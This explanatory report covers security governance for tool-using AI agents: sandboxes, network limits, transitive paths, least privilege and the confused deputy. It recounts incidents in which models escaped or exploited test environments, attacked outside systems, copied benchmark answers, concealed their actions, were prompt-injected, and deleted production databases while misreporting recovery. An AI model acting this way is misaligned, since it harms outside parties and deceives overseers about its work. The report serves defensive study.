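# Security governance failures in AI systems with tool access and sandboxes, and how to assess them

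## What tool-using AI systems are, and what counts as a governance failure

A tool-using AI system is an AI model, usually a large language model, connected to ordinary software that carries out the actions the model selects. It can run commands, read files, query databases, send messages or release code. Developers call such a system an agent, meaning a model that works towards a task in a loop, choosing actions and receiving their results. Firms use agents to repair software and handle support requests, and laboratories use them to test how well a new model can attack a computer network. To limit what an agent can do, organisations use permissions, written rules, approval steps, monitoring and sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to restrict what code run inside them can read, change and reach.

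Security governance is the work people do to decide which of those limits an agent needs, maintain them, check that they work and respond when they fail. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and one government institute disclosed that agents under test had acted against real companies and people. The models' conduct contributed to these incidents, as did settings that nobody had checked and decisions that nobody had revisited.

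*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the parts of an agentic system as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Unlike generative AI that only produces text or images for a person to use, an agent takes actions itself, often towards a loosely specified goal, and some agents create sub-agents and delegate work to them. The agencies group the risks into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure (failures that spread between connected agents and tools) and accountability. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and they warn that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents.

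### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence of steps that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out most of the actions that affect the world.

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, and the user's request.
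2. The model reads the prompt and produces text. The text is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as list the files in a folder.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out.
4. The harness adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

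The model on its own only produces text. It cannot open a file or a network connection, and a tool call has no effect until the harness executes it. It is therefore natural to check calls in the harness before they run, since it can refuse a call however good the model's reasons look.

All new information during a run also reaches the model as text, in one growing prompt. Codex gives each item in that prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight it should have. But a bug report or web page that a tool fetches ends up in the same prompt as the instructions, and an agent may treat a sentence from either as an order, which is called prompt injection.

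The Codex harness inserts a message to tell the agent which folders it may write to, what network access it has and when to ask the user for permission. The sandbox is a separate piece of software, so its actual limits can differ from those in the message. It may also cover less than people assume. Bolin notes that in Codex the sandbox applies only to the built-in shell tool, and tools from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

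Agents also work quickly and can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, before control returns to the user. A procedure that relies on a colleague noticing something odd along the way is therefore unlikely to work well.

### Where a limit can sit

A firm might use a coding agent to repair failing tests. The agent has a shell, which runs commands inside a sandbox. It installs the libraries the code needs from a package mirror, an internal copy of public software libraries, so it does not have to contact the internet. A ticket reader fetches bug reports, some of them written by customers. The agent also holds a deployment token, a credential that proves its identity to the release system and lets it put repaired code on the firm's servers. Normally, when a test fails, the agent reads the ticket, installs any missing library, edits the code, reruns the test and releases the fix.

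The firm can limit this agent through its environment, its credentials, its instructions, an approval step or a monitor. In this environment, the sandbox can block all changes outside the project folder and all network connections except the one to the mirror. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* contrasts such boundaries, which determine what an agent can reach, with training and prompts, which shape only what it tends to do. A boundary that works protects against careless users, misbehaving models and outside attackers. Similarly, if the harness keeps the deployment token outside the sandbox and uses it on the agent's behalf, code inside the sandbox cannot leak it.

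It takes less work to instruct the agent, in its prompt, to install packages only from the mirror and to release code only to the service named in the ticket. A well-trained model will usually comply, but not always. Anthropic reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. That is a strong result for a defence of this type, but some attacks still succeed, and an agent that runs every night gives an attacker many attempts.

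With an approval step, the harness holds a tool call until a person or a second model allows it to run. The firm might require this only for releases. A monitor reads the record of calls and results, during the run or afterwards, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Unless the monitor can stop the run by itself, its value depends on who receives the alert and what that person is allowed to do about it.

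### Defining a governance failure

NIST, the US standards agency, describes governance as determining objectives, setting direction, and monitoring performance to make adjustments. In its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST also expects organisations to establish and communicate roles, responsibilities and authorities for managing cybersecurity risk. For agents, a governance failure can be defined more specifically as a failure to assign, decide on, verify or act on a control.

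Each kind of failure could occur with the coding agent. If no named person is responsible for the package mirror, the firm has failed to assign. If the agent holds its deployment token all night by default and nobody considered whether it should, the firm has failed to decide. If the team believes the sandbox blocks internet access but has never tried to open a connection from inside it, the team has failed to verify. If someone reads an alert and lets the run continue without investigating, the firm has failed to act.

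After Anthropic's models reached outside companies' systems during tests, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) listed checks that could have helped, including validating every route to the internet before the tests began. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it acknowledges in its *Incident Report* that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

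Financial auditing has an older and more exact vocabulary for this. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, separates deficiencies in design from deficiencies in operation. A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or would not meet its objective even if it worked as designed. A deficiency in operation exists when a well-designed control does not work as designed, or when the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do so effectively. The clause about authority applies well to agents. If the firm's monitor flags a strange release, and the engineer on call understands the alert but has no right to stop the agent, the control is deficient by the auditors' definition even though the software worked.

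The same standard requires auditors to test a control directly, rather than infer that it works from the absence of detected misstatements. Owners of agents often have little evidence beyond the absence of detected incidents. This is weak evidence, because incidents can go undetected for months. Anthropic, for example, discovered in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into outside systems during a test the previous January.

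The definition needs limits, because someone could in principle have prevented almost any accident. A bad outcome does not by itself prove a governance failure. If nobody knew about a flaw and the firm had made reasonable checks, the flaw alone is not evidence of bad governance, though a slow response to it may be. Running with a known weakness is not a governance failure either, if the firm has properly accepted the risk by recording a decision with a reason, an owner and an expiry date. The decision may turn out to be wrong, but somebody made it and can revisit it. Conversely, a mirror that nobody owns is a governance failure even if nothing happens to it.

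### Software flaws, model misbehaviour and governance in one event

A software flaw is an error in code. A misconfiguration is a setting that allows access its owners believed was blocked, so nobody needs to exploit an error to get in. According to NIST's glossary entry for *misconfiguration*, the agency generally counts both as vulnerabilities, but one of its validation programmes reserves "vulnerability" for software flaws. The narrower usage is more helpful for agents, because a vendor can repair a flaw for all its customers, but each firm has to check its own settings.

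In model misbehaviour, by contrast, the agent takes a harmful action that no one asked for. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the independent evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and took some step to conceal or misrepresent what it had done. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every case. Whether anyone applies that monitoring is a matter of governance. METR also cautions that it relies mostly on public reporting and cannot rule out much more severe cases.

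A single incident at the firm can involve all of these. A test needs a library that the mirror does not hold, and the agent's instructions forbid downloads from anywhere else. The mirror's software has a bug that lets a caller reach the internet, and the agent finds the bug and uses it to fetch the library. The vendor had published a fix three weeks earlier, but its notice went to a mailbox that nobody owned. The bug is a software flaw, the agent's use of it against instructions is model misbehaviour, and the unowned mailbox is a governance failure. An investigation that ended with the patch would leave the mailbox without an owner, so the next notice could be missed too.

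Investigators can settle on one cause too early. In July 2026, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access and seemed to believe it. By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment. Closer study of the transcripts, and experiments that re-ran the models with altered evidence, indicated that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic still held that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. These findings are compatible, and both the isolation of the test environments and the models' behavior need fixing.

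### Tests with the safeguards off

Several of the 2026 incidents took place during tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Developers normally release a model with classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests and actions, but they switch these filters off for such tests. OpenAI says it does this to estimate the model's maximum ability, which it needs to know to design the safeguards. AISI tests in a similar way to reproduce what a capable human attacker could do.

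"Safeguards off" can mean different things. The Claude models in Anthropic's July disclosure ran without classifiers and the usual monitoring against misuse, but kept their safety training. OpenAI's models also had a reduced tendency to refuse cyber tasks, according to the company's first statement, quoted in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. In both cases, the sandbox had to prevent harm that the missing safeguards would otherwise have helped prevent. Anthropic accepts that such testing is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. It later found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it first disclosed.

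A common form of the test is the capture-the-flag exercise, which human security specialists also use for training. The tester gives the model a fictional scenario and hides secret information, the "flag", on another machine in the network. The model has to break in and retrieve it by any method it can find. Anthropic started its cyber evaluations in February 2025 with 40 such challenges. The format complicates containment because testers instruct the model to attack and good exercises closely imitate real systems, so the model cannot tell from a realistic-looking target alone that it has left the exercise.

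### What the press calls an escape

The summer's incidents were of three different kinds, though press coverage tended to group them together. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) describes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as all having escaped their test environments. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) includes AISI's case in what it calls a wave of agents breaching sandboxes and outside systems, but notes that several of the cases involved an unintended opening.

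A sandbox escape, in the strict sense, means reaching something outside the sandbox by exploiting a flaw in its boundary. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had done this. They used a previously unknown flaw in an internal package service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

A model does not have to defeat any security control when someone has left a path open by mistake. This happened in Anthropic's incidents and with Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The security firm Frontier Security was testing the model's defensive skills in an environment it expected to be closed, but a misconfiguration had left outbound internet access on. Kimi K3 probed its surroundings, found that it could reach the code-hosting site GitHub, and copied the benchmark's answers. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi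 K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports a dispute over whether to blame the model or the configuration. Both can be blamed, because copying the answers was cheating and the open connection was an error that a simple test from inside the sandbox could have found.

An agent may also exceed its scope (the targets and actions its task authorises) using access that its owners granted on purpose. When agents in AISI's tests tried to deceive real software developers, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and it stated that no model had escaped its sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes AISI's case, where access was deliberate, from Anthropic's own, which involved a misconfiguration.

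The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An unknown flaw calls for a second barrier and people who respond quickly when the first one fails, while an open path calls for a connection test before the run starts. Neither remedy does much to stop an agent from misusing a connection it is supposed to have. With only its deployment token, the firm's coding agent could release code to a server that the ticket never mentioned, even if every network rule in the sandbox worked correctly.

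## Isolation: what a sandbox encloses and what it leaves reachable

Computer scientists studied how to confine untrustworthy programs decades before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Operating systems could already stop the program from reading anything the customer had not supplied, but it was harder to stop it from passing the supplied data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves the customer with no evidence that anything went wrong.

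Lampson listed several ways for the data to get out. The program could write it to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could encode a few bits in the bill for its services, which is a legitimate channel because the owner has to receive the bill. It could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, which the owner could observe from another program. Lampson called this last route a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information.

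The simplest remedy, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson considered this impractical because even ordinary input and output involve the operating system. He instead proposed transitivity, the rule that any program a confined program calls must itself be trusted or confined. A trusted program is one that the customer believes will neither leak the data nor help another program leak it. Some failures that developers and researchers reported in 2026 violated this rule. In these cases, the agent had no direct route to the internet but could call a service that had one.

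Lampson's note is about leaks, but an agent can also delete files or attack other machines, so a definition of isolation for agents has to cover damage as well as leaks. Isolation can be defined as a claim that code inside a given environment can reach, meaning affect or pass information to, only a certain set of files, processes, hosts and services. "The agent runs in a sandbox" does not specify that set. For the firm's coding agent, a usable claim would be that commands in its shell can change the project folder, connect to the package mirror, and reach nothing else. A flaw in the boundary or a careless setting could make that claim false. Even if the claim is true of every direct connection, it could mislead people if the mirror itself connects to the internet.

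### From process restrictions to virtual machines

Every program uses system calls to request access to files, memory and the network from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Kernels are large and contain bugs, so a program that can make system calls may be able to exploit a bug and take over the whole machine. Isolation technologies differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the confined code can reach.

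The lightest technology is a set of restrictions that the kernel places on a chosen process, for example by refusing any write outside one folder. Coding agents on developers' own computers generally work this way. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, according to Anthropic's sandbox documentation. OpenAI's Codex uses the same two tools and also filters system calls on Linux, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains. There is no separate machine to maintain, but the confined program still calls the host's kernel directly. The developers of gVisor, a rival technology, describe such a program as one system call away from compromising the host. They also point out that somebody has to tailor the restrictions to each program, because restrictions loose enough for every program expose most of the kernel.

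These process sandboxes also enclose less than users might expect. In Claude Code, the sandbox is off by default. When a developer turns it on, shell commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer adds, but they can read almost every file on the computer, including those that contain credentials. Much as in Codex, the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in file tools, connections to outside tool servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) work outside it. If a missing component keeps the sandbox from starting, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it.

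Some common software, such as Docker, does not work inside this sandbox. A developer can choose to run it outside the sandbox, where its commands have the developer's full access. An administrator can require the sandbox to start, forbid retries outside it and restrict who may widen it, but otherwise the defaults apply. In a comparison of isolation methods, Anthropic judges the shell sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended runs. It suits a developer who is present and working on reasonably trusted code.

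A container gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and the other processes on the machine. It can enclose the whole agent, including the file tools and hooks that a shell sandbox leaves out. Organisations that already release software in containers can reuse their infrastructure, and most development tools run in them unchanged. But all the containers on a machine normally share its kernel. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that containers running untrusted code are a potential risk to that kernel, and offers extra layers to separate the two. OpenAI also warns that if Codex runs in a development container with Codex's own sandbox switched off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. It recommends this arrangement only for trusted repositories.

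gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program in user space, the part of the system where applications run. It intercepts each system call and handles it with its own code, and no call passes straight through to the host. An attacker would therefore have to exploit both gVisor and the Linux kernel, which have no code in common. The second kernel makes a limited set of calls to the host itself, and the two still share a processor, so gVisor offers little protection against attacks that exploit the processor hardware.

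gVisor slows programs down, especially those that make many system calls, and programs cannot use any kernel feature that its developers have not rebuilt. It works without hardware support for virtualisation and can release memory it no longer needs, which suits platforms that run code for many customers on the same machines. gVisor's *Security Model* acknowledges that a gap remains, because an attacker does not need to break out of a container if a vulnerable service is reachable over the network.

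A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, running on simulated hardware that a program called a hypervisor provides. MicroVMs such as Firecracker are virtual machines with most of the simulated devices removed, so they start quickly and use less memory. Virtual machines on the same host still share the hypervisor and the physical processor, and each also shares with the host any files, screens or connections that people set up between them. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but note the overhead of reserving resources and starting a full kernel for each one. They also argue that using virtualisation hardware does not by itself make a system more secure, because security depends heavily on which parts of the host the virtual machine exposes.

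Virtual machines suit unattended work and untrusted code, and Anthropic runs its cloud coding sessions in them. The firm's agent works overnight and reads text from customers, so a microVM with process restrictions inside it would be sensible. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar but more general advice, recommending hypervisor isolation as a bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

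### What tests show about sandbox strength

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) contains the Centre's advice and the most systematic measurements. The team, from the University of Oxford and AISI, built 18 containers and gave each a known weakness, from careless settings to kernel bugs. They told the model under test to get out and retrieve a file from the machine outside. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped its container would still be enclosed.

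In the first round, the best models succeeded in about half of their attempts. They easily solved the tasks with careless settings but none of those in the two hardest groups. Many attempts cost around a dollar. Within two months of publication, the team had tested newer models, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. Its budget was 40 times larger than the first models', so the two rounds are not directly comparable. Even so, a firm that judged its containers adequate from the first results would have had to reconsider within those two months.

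The benchmark tests whether a model can exploit an existing weakness. Every container had one, and there were no defenders or monitoring, so the success rates do not estimate the chance of escape from a well-maintained system. An incidental finding may be more useful to people who run sandboxes. During development, the models found four ways out that the team had not planned. Two relied on default login details that the builders had left in place, even though they were specialists who were thinking about escape at the time.

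Virtual machines have been tested less systematically, but the early evidence is not reassuring. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, a security-specialised OpenAI model, to escape the kind of virtual machine Dinaburg normally uses as a sandbox. By Dinaburg's count it succeeded three times, although the first attempt crashed the host. It escaped again after Dinaburg installed the available updates, and again after Dinaburg rebuilt the virtualisation software from its newest source code. However, the agent was run from the host, so a confined agent might know less about its surroundings, and the machine was a developer's computer with no special hardening.

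Dinaburg's explanation applies to any virtual machine that people use for real work. Users need to see its screen, move files in and out, and usually give it some network access. Each of these requires software that the machine shares with its host, and that software can contain flaws.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never against each other on a shared benchmark, so nobody can yet rank the designs with much confidence. Commercial products have faced public attack at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, which introduced a category for coding agents in 2026. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targets: Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Entries had to work through ordinary use of the product, and the organisers excluded attacks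 that depended on unsafe modes or merely persuaded the model to produce forbidden text.

A stronger boundary seems worth having, because each layer removes weaknesses that a model could otherwise exploit. But an organisation probably should not rely on a single boundary of any type to keep a dangerous run safe, particularly when the model is good at finding software flaws.

### Limits on the network

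Traffic that leaves an environment is called egress. The usual starting point for controlling it is default deny, where the sandbox blocks every destination except those on an allowlist. A denylist blocks only the destinations it names, so somebody has to think of every dangerous one in advance. Rashidi describes a test of a related control, denylists of shell commands, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 lists collected from GitHub proved fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

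Both major coding agents now block network access by default in their sandboxes. Codex starts with network access off, and Claude Code's list of allowed domains starts empty. On Linux, Claude Code gives a sandboxed command a private network with no connection to the real one. The command can reach outside hosts only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested hostname against the list and makes or refuses the connection. If the host is not on the list, Claude Code can ask the user, refer the request to a second model or refuse it, depending on its settings. OpenAI describes a similar network policy for its own staff's use of Codex. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

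A proxy of this kind controls where traffic goes but has much less control over what the traffic contains. Most web traffic is encrypted, and by default Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt it. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's can create a route for stealing data, since anyone can open an account there. Firms with stricter requirements can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but they must then run another sensitive service. Codex checks whether an allowed domain name leads to a public address, but OpenAI says this reduces the risk of a misleading DNS answer without eliminating it. Where attackers may control DNS answers, OpenAI advises also enforcing the limits at a lower level of the network.

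Default deny also breaks many database clients and some other tools. They don't use the proxy, so they can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox even when their destination is on the allowlist. A developer who needs one can run it outside the sandbox, where no network limit applies. An exception added to make a test pass can therefore allow much more network access than the test requires.

Limits on files and limits on the network depend on each other. If an agent can read the whole disk and connect anywhere, a malicious instruction in a bug report could make it send out the developer's private keys. Blocking the network prevents this, but an agent that can write anywhere on the disk could get around the block by changing a program that somebody later runs with full network access. For this reason, Anthropic built its sandbox around both kinds of isolation. In its documentation, it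 advises users who loosen one limit to check that the change does not undo the other.

Even with both limits in place, a sandbox that allows any egress can leak whatever the agent can read. One route is the connection to the model, since an agent that uses a hosted model sends its prompts and the files it reads to the model's provider. This is another reason to keep the deployment token outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, code an agent writes can use any credentials in its environment.

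### Transitive paths and the reachability graph

A transitive path is a route to a forbidden destination through an intermediate service that the agent is allowed to use. The easiest way to find such paths is to draw a graph in which each component is a point, and an arrow runs from one component to another if the first can make the second do something or can pass it information. Code inside the sandbox may affect any component it can reach through a chain of arrows, but the sandbox's settings control only the first arrow in each chain.

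For the firm's coding agent, arrows run from the shell to the project folder, the package mirror, and the kernel or hypervisor underneath. Another arrow runs from the mirror to the public registries it copies packages from. If the mirror's server has ordinary network access, the mirror also has arrows to every other site on the internet.

The model can act through the harness as well as the shell. Arrows run from the harness to the ticket reader and the release system, and from the release system to the firm's servers. The graph also includes customers, because the agent reads their tickets. Other arrows run from the project folder to the editors, version control and build tools of the people who will use the repaired code.

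The sandbox blocks direct connections from the shell to the internet, but the shell can reach a package mirror, which can reach the internet. Whether the agent can use this path depends on the mirror. A mirror that works as intended only fetches packages from a few registries for the agent. One with a flaw or an overly permissive setting may fetch anything from anywhere. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts how, in OpenAI's summer incident, the agents got out through the package proxy, which was their only permitted egress.

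Even a perfect package mirror lets some information through. It has to bring in code written by strangers, and it has to accept requests from the agent. Because the agent chooses what to request, its requests can convey information to an observer, as the bill could in Lampson's example. Lampson's easier alternative for such channels was to limit how much information they can carry. A firm could similarly limit the number and form of the requests its mirror accepts.

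Removing an arrow removes every path that runs through it, but the agent loses whatever the arrow was for.

| Link | What it leads to | What the firm loses by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell to package mirror | Public registries and possibly the whole internet | The agent cannot install a library that it finds missing during a run |
| Customers' tickets to prompt | Instructions from strangers | The agent does not know what is broken until an employee rewrites the ticket |
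| Harness to release system | The firm's live servers | Fixes made overnight wait until somebody releases them |
| Project folder to developers' tools | The computers of everyone who opens the code | Nobody can use the agent's work |
| Shell to host kernel | Everything on the host machine | Nothing can run, although a second kernel can stand in between |

Few firms would accept all of these losses, and some of the links are the reason for having the agent. Narrowing a link or cutting the path further along is often better. For example, the firm could keep the agent's connection to the mirror but remove the mirror's connection to the internet. Employees would then have to load approved packages into the mirror on a schedule, and the agent would sometimes have to wait for a new library, but it would remain nearly as useful.

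Codex's cloud service instead limits network access by phase. A setup phase has network access and installs the libraries the project specifies. The service then removes any stored secrets and starts the agent phase, which is offline by default. This works well when the project's requirements are known in advance, but if a repair turns out to need a library nobody listed, the user may be tempted to turn on internet access for the whole run.

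If the mirror has to stay online, the firm has two options under Lampson's rule. It can confine the mirror, allowing it to contact only the registries it copies from. Or it can trust the mirror, which should mean patching it promptly and treating it as part of the sandbox's boundary. A team that checks only the sandbox's own settings is likely to do neither, because those settings list the mirror simply as an approved destination.

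Filtering products can have the same problem. In October 2026 the security startup AIR reported a weakness in Vercel Sandbox, a commercial service for running code in isolation. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that an agent could make an approved server pass data to an unapproved one, while the sandbox recorded contact only with the approved server. An allowlist of destinations covers the first step of each path, and the filter did not detect the second. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited this, although it could not rule it out, and said Vercel had told it that a fix would take time.

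Intermediaries can also run on the developer's own machine. Databases, debuggers and system services often accept requests from any program on the same computer, on the assumption that local programs are trustworthy. Claude Code's sandbox blocks direct connections to them by default. On macOS, a developer who wants the agent to test a local website can allow these connections, but the setting opens every local service at once. Anthropic warns that a service with no login requirement could then act outside the sandbox on the agent's behalf. Access to the service that controls Docker is more dangerous because it amounts to access to the host.

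### The reverse path: files that trusted software later uses

An agent can also affect the outside without making any connection, by writing a file inside the sandbox that trusted software outside later reads and acts on. Besides source code, a project folder contains many such files, including editor settings, scripts that run automatically when a developer commits a change, and settings for the agent itself. If the agent can change its own settings file, it may start its next session with wider permissions.

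In July 2026 the security firm Pillar published a series of findings on four coding agents: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that in almost every case the agent could escape without breaking the sandbox itself. It only had to write content that trusted software on the host later executed, loaded, scanned or assumed to be harmless. Pillar concludes that an agent's blast radius, meaning everything that could be harmed if it acted wrongly, includes whatever it can write that the host later trusts. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* adds that the attacks require a developer to trust a poisoned repository. Pillar rejects the argument that this makes the attacks hard to carry out, because developers routinely open unfamiliar repositories.

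A few days later, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that researchers had shown how another desktop agent, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, could reach files outside its sandbox on a Mac. Anthropic had partially mitigated the problem.

Developers of coding agents have responded to this class of weakness with protected paths, which are files inside the writable folder that the agent cannot change. Codex makes the version-control folder and its own settings folders read-only. Claude Code has a longer list, which includes editor settings, the startup files that a shell runs when it opens, and the scripts that version control runs automatically. Claude Code offers no way to exempt a single protected file. As a result of the protection, some ordinary version-control operations fail inside the sandbox because they need to replace a protected file. Claude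 Code may then offer to run the command outside the sandbox, and a developer who approves such offers out of habit loses the protection.

A list of protected paths is also a denylist, so it covers only the files that somebody thought to include. It may miss settings files that software unknown to the agent's developers loads from the project folder. Anthropic's separate tool for enclosing the entire agent draws up its list only once on Linux, when it starts, so it does not protect repositories that the agent creates later. Anthropic therefore advises users to inspect anything created during an unattended run once the run has ended.

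The firm cannot close the reverse path completely, because the agent's purpose is to write code that will run elsewhere, but it can reduce what crosses. It could give developers only a patch containing the changes to source files, instead of letting them open the agent's folder directly, and it could delete the rest of the environment after each run. OpenAI recommends patch-based work for Codex and advises users to review its changes as they would a colleague's. The firm could also first run the repaired code in a second sandbox with no deployment token and no connection to the mirror. These steps make each repair slower, and a reviewer may still miss a harmful change in a long patch, but a planted settings file would no longer reach a developer's computer unless somebody chose to include it.

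## Authority: the permissions and credentials an agent holds

Isolation limits which systems an agent can reach, while authority is what the agent may do on those systems. Suppose the firm's coding agent runs in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the release system. If the agent's deployment token also permits deleting databases, the agent can delete the firm's production data, the live data that customers depend on, without escaping the sandbox. A network rule would not help, because a request to release a fix and a request to delete a database go to the same address.

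Services usually check a credential in two steps. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may do what it asks. Authorisation is harder with agents because the person who set the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should therefore decide whether to authorise each tool call, instead of granting broad access when the agent starts.

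### Least privilege, ambient authority and capabilities

The basic rule for limiting authority is that every program should have the least privilege it needs to do its job. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited the rule to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) included it among their design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* and applied it to users as well as programs. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error, which is also the main reason to apply it to agents.

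Limiting a program to the permissions it needs is easier with ordinary software than with agents. A payroll program does the same few things every month, so an administrator can list what it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), a review of how older security principles fit agents, observes that a language model can act as many different programs, depending on what someone asks of it. Developers typically respond by giving the agent access to all its tools for every task, whether or not the task requires them.

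This kind of access is called ambient authority. The permissions apply to everything a program does, and the program doesn't have to specify which one it is using or why. When a developer starts a coding agent on a laptop, the agent often has a lot of ambient authority because it inherits the developer's logins and keys.

The main alternative is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may access the object named in the ticket. *Confused Deputy*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, uses the example of a file descriptor, a handle that an operating system gives to a program for one open file. A program that holds only that handle cannot damage any other file, regardless of its instructions.

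### The confused deputy

Ambient authority is most dangerous when a program acts for more than one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the standard example, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) stored in a system folder called SYSX.

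1. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file in SYSX. To make this possible, Tymshare's staff gave the compiler a licence to write to files in that folder.
2. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
3. Tymshare also kept its billing records in SYSX. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output.
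4. The compiler asked the operating system to open the billing file. The operating system found that the compiler's licence covered SYSX and allowed the request. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no right to change the billing file, and every component worked as its programmers intended. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some people could legitimately send output there. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

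In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have made the compiler send the debugging output there.

The firm's coding agent is also a deputy. It takes instructions from employees, reads tickets from customers, and acts with the firm's deployment token. If a ticket names the wrong service, by mistake or as an attempt at prompt injection, and the agent follows it, the release system will accept the request because the token is valid. The agent is easier to misdirect than the compiler because a model receives everything in one prompt, whereas the compiler received the customer's file name separately from its own code. Instead of the deployment token, the harness could give each run a capability to release code to one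 service. The agent could still release bad code to that service, but no ticket could redirect the release to another.

### Deletions and outages in production

In a well-known early case from July 2025, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online coding platform. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted the live database. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent did this during a code freeze, despite instructions to make no more changes without permission, and that the deletion removed records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

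The agent told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. Replit then added automatic separation of development and production databases, better restoration, and a planning-only mode for the agent. Before these changes, an agent doing development work could delete production data, and a written instruction was the main thing stopping it.

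In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let its Kiro coding agent make changes to a system that customers use to track their spending. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not obtained the second approval such changes normally require.

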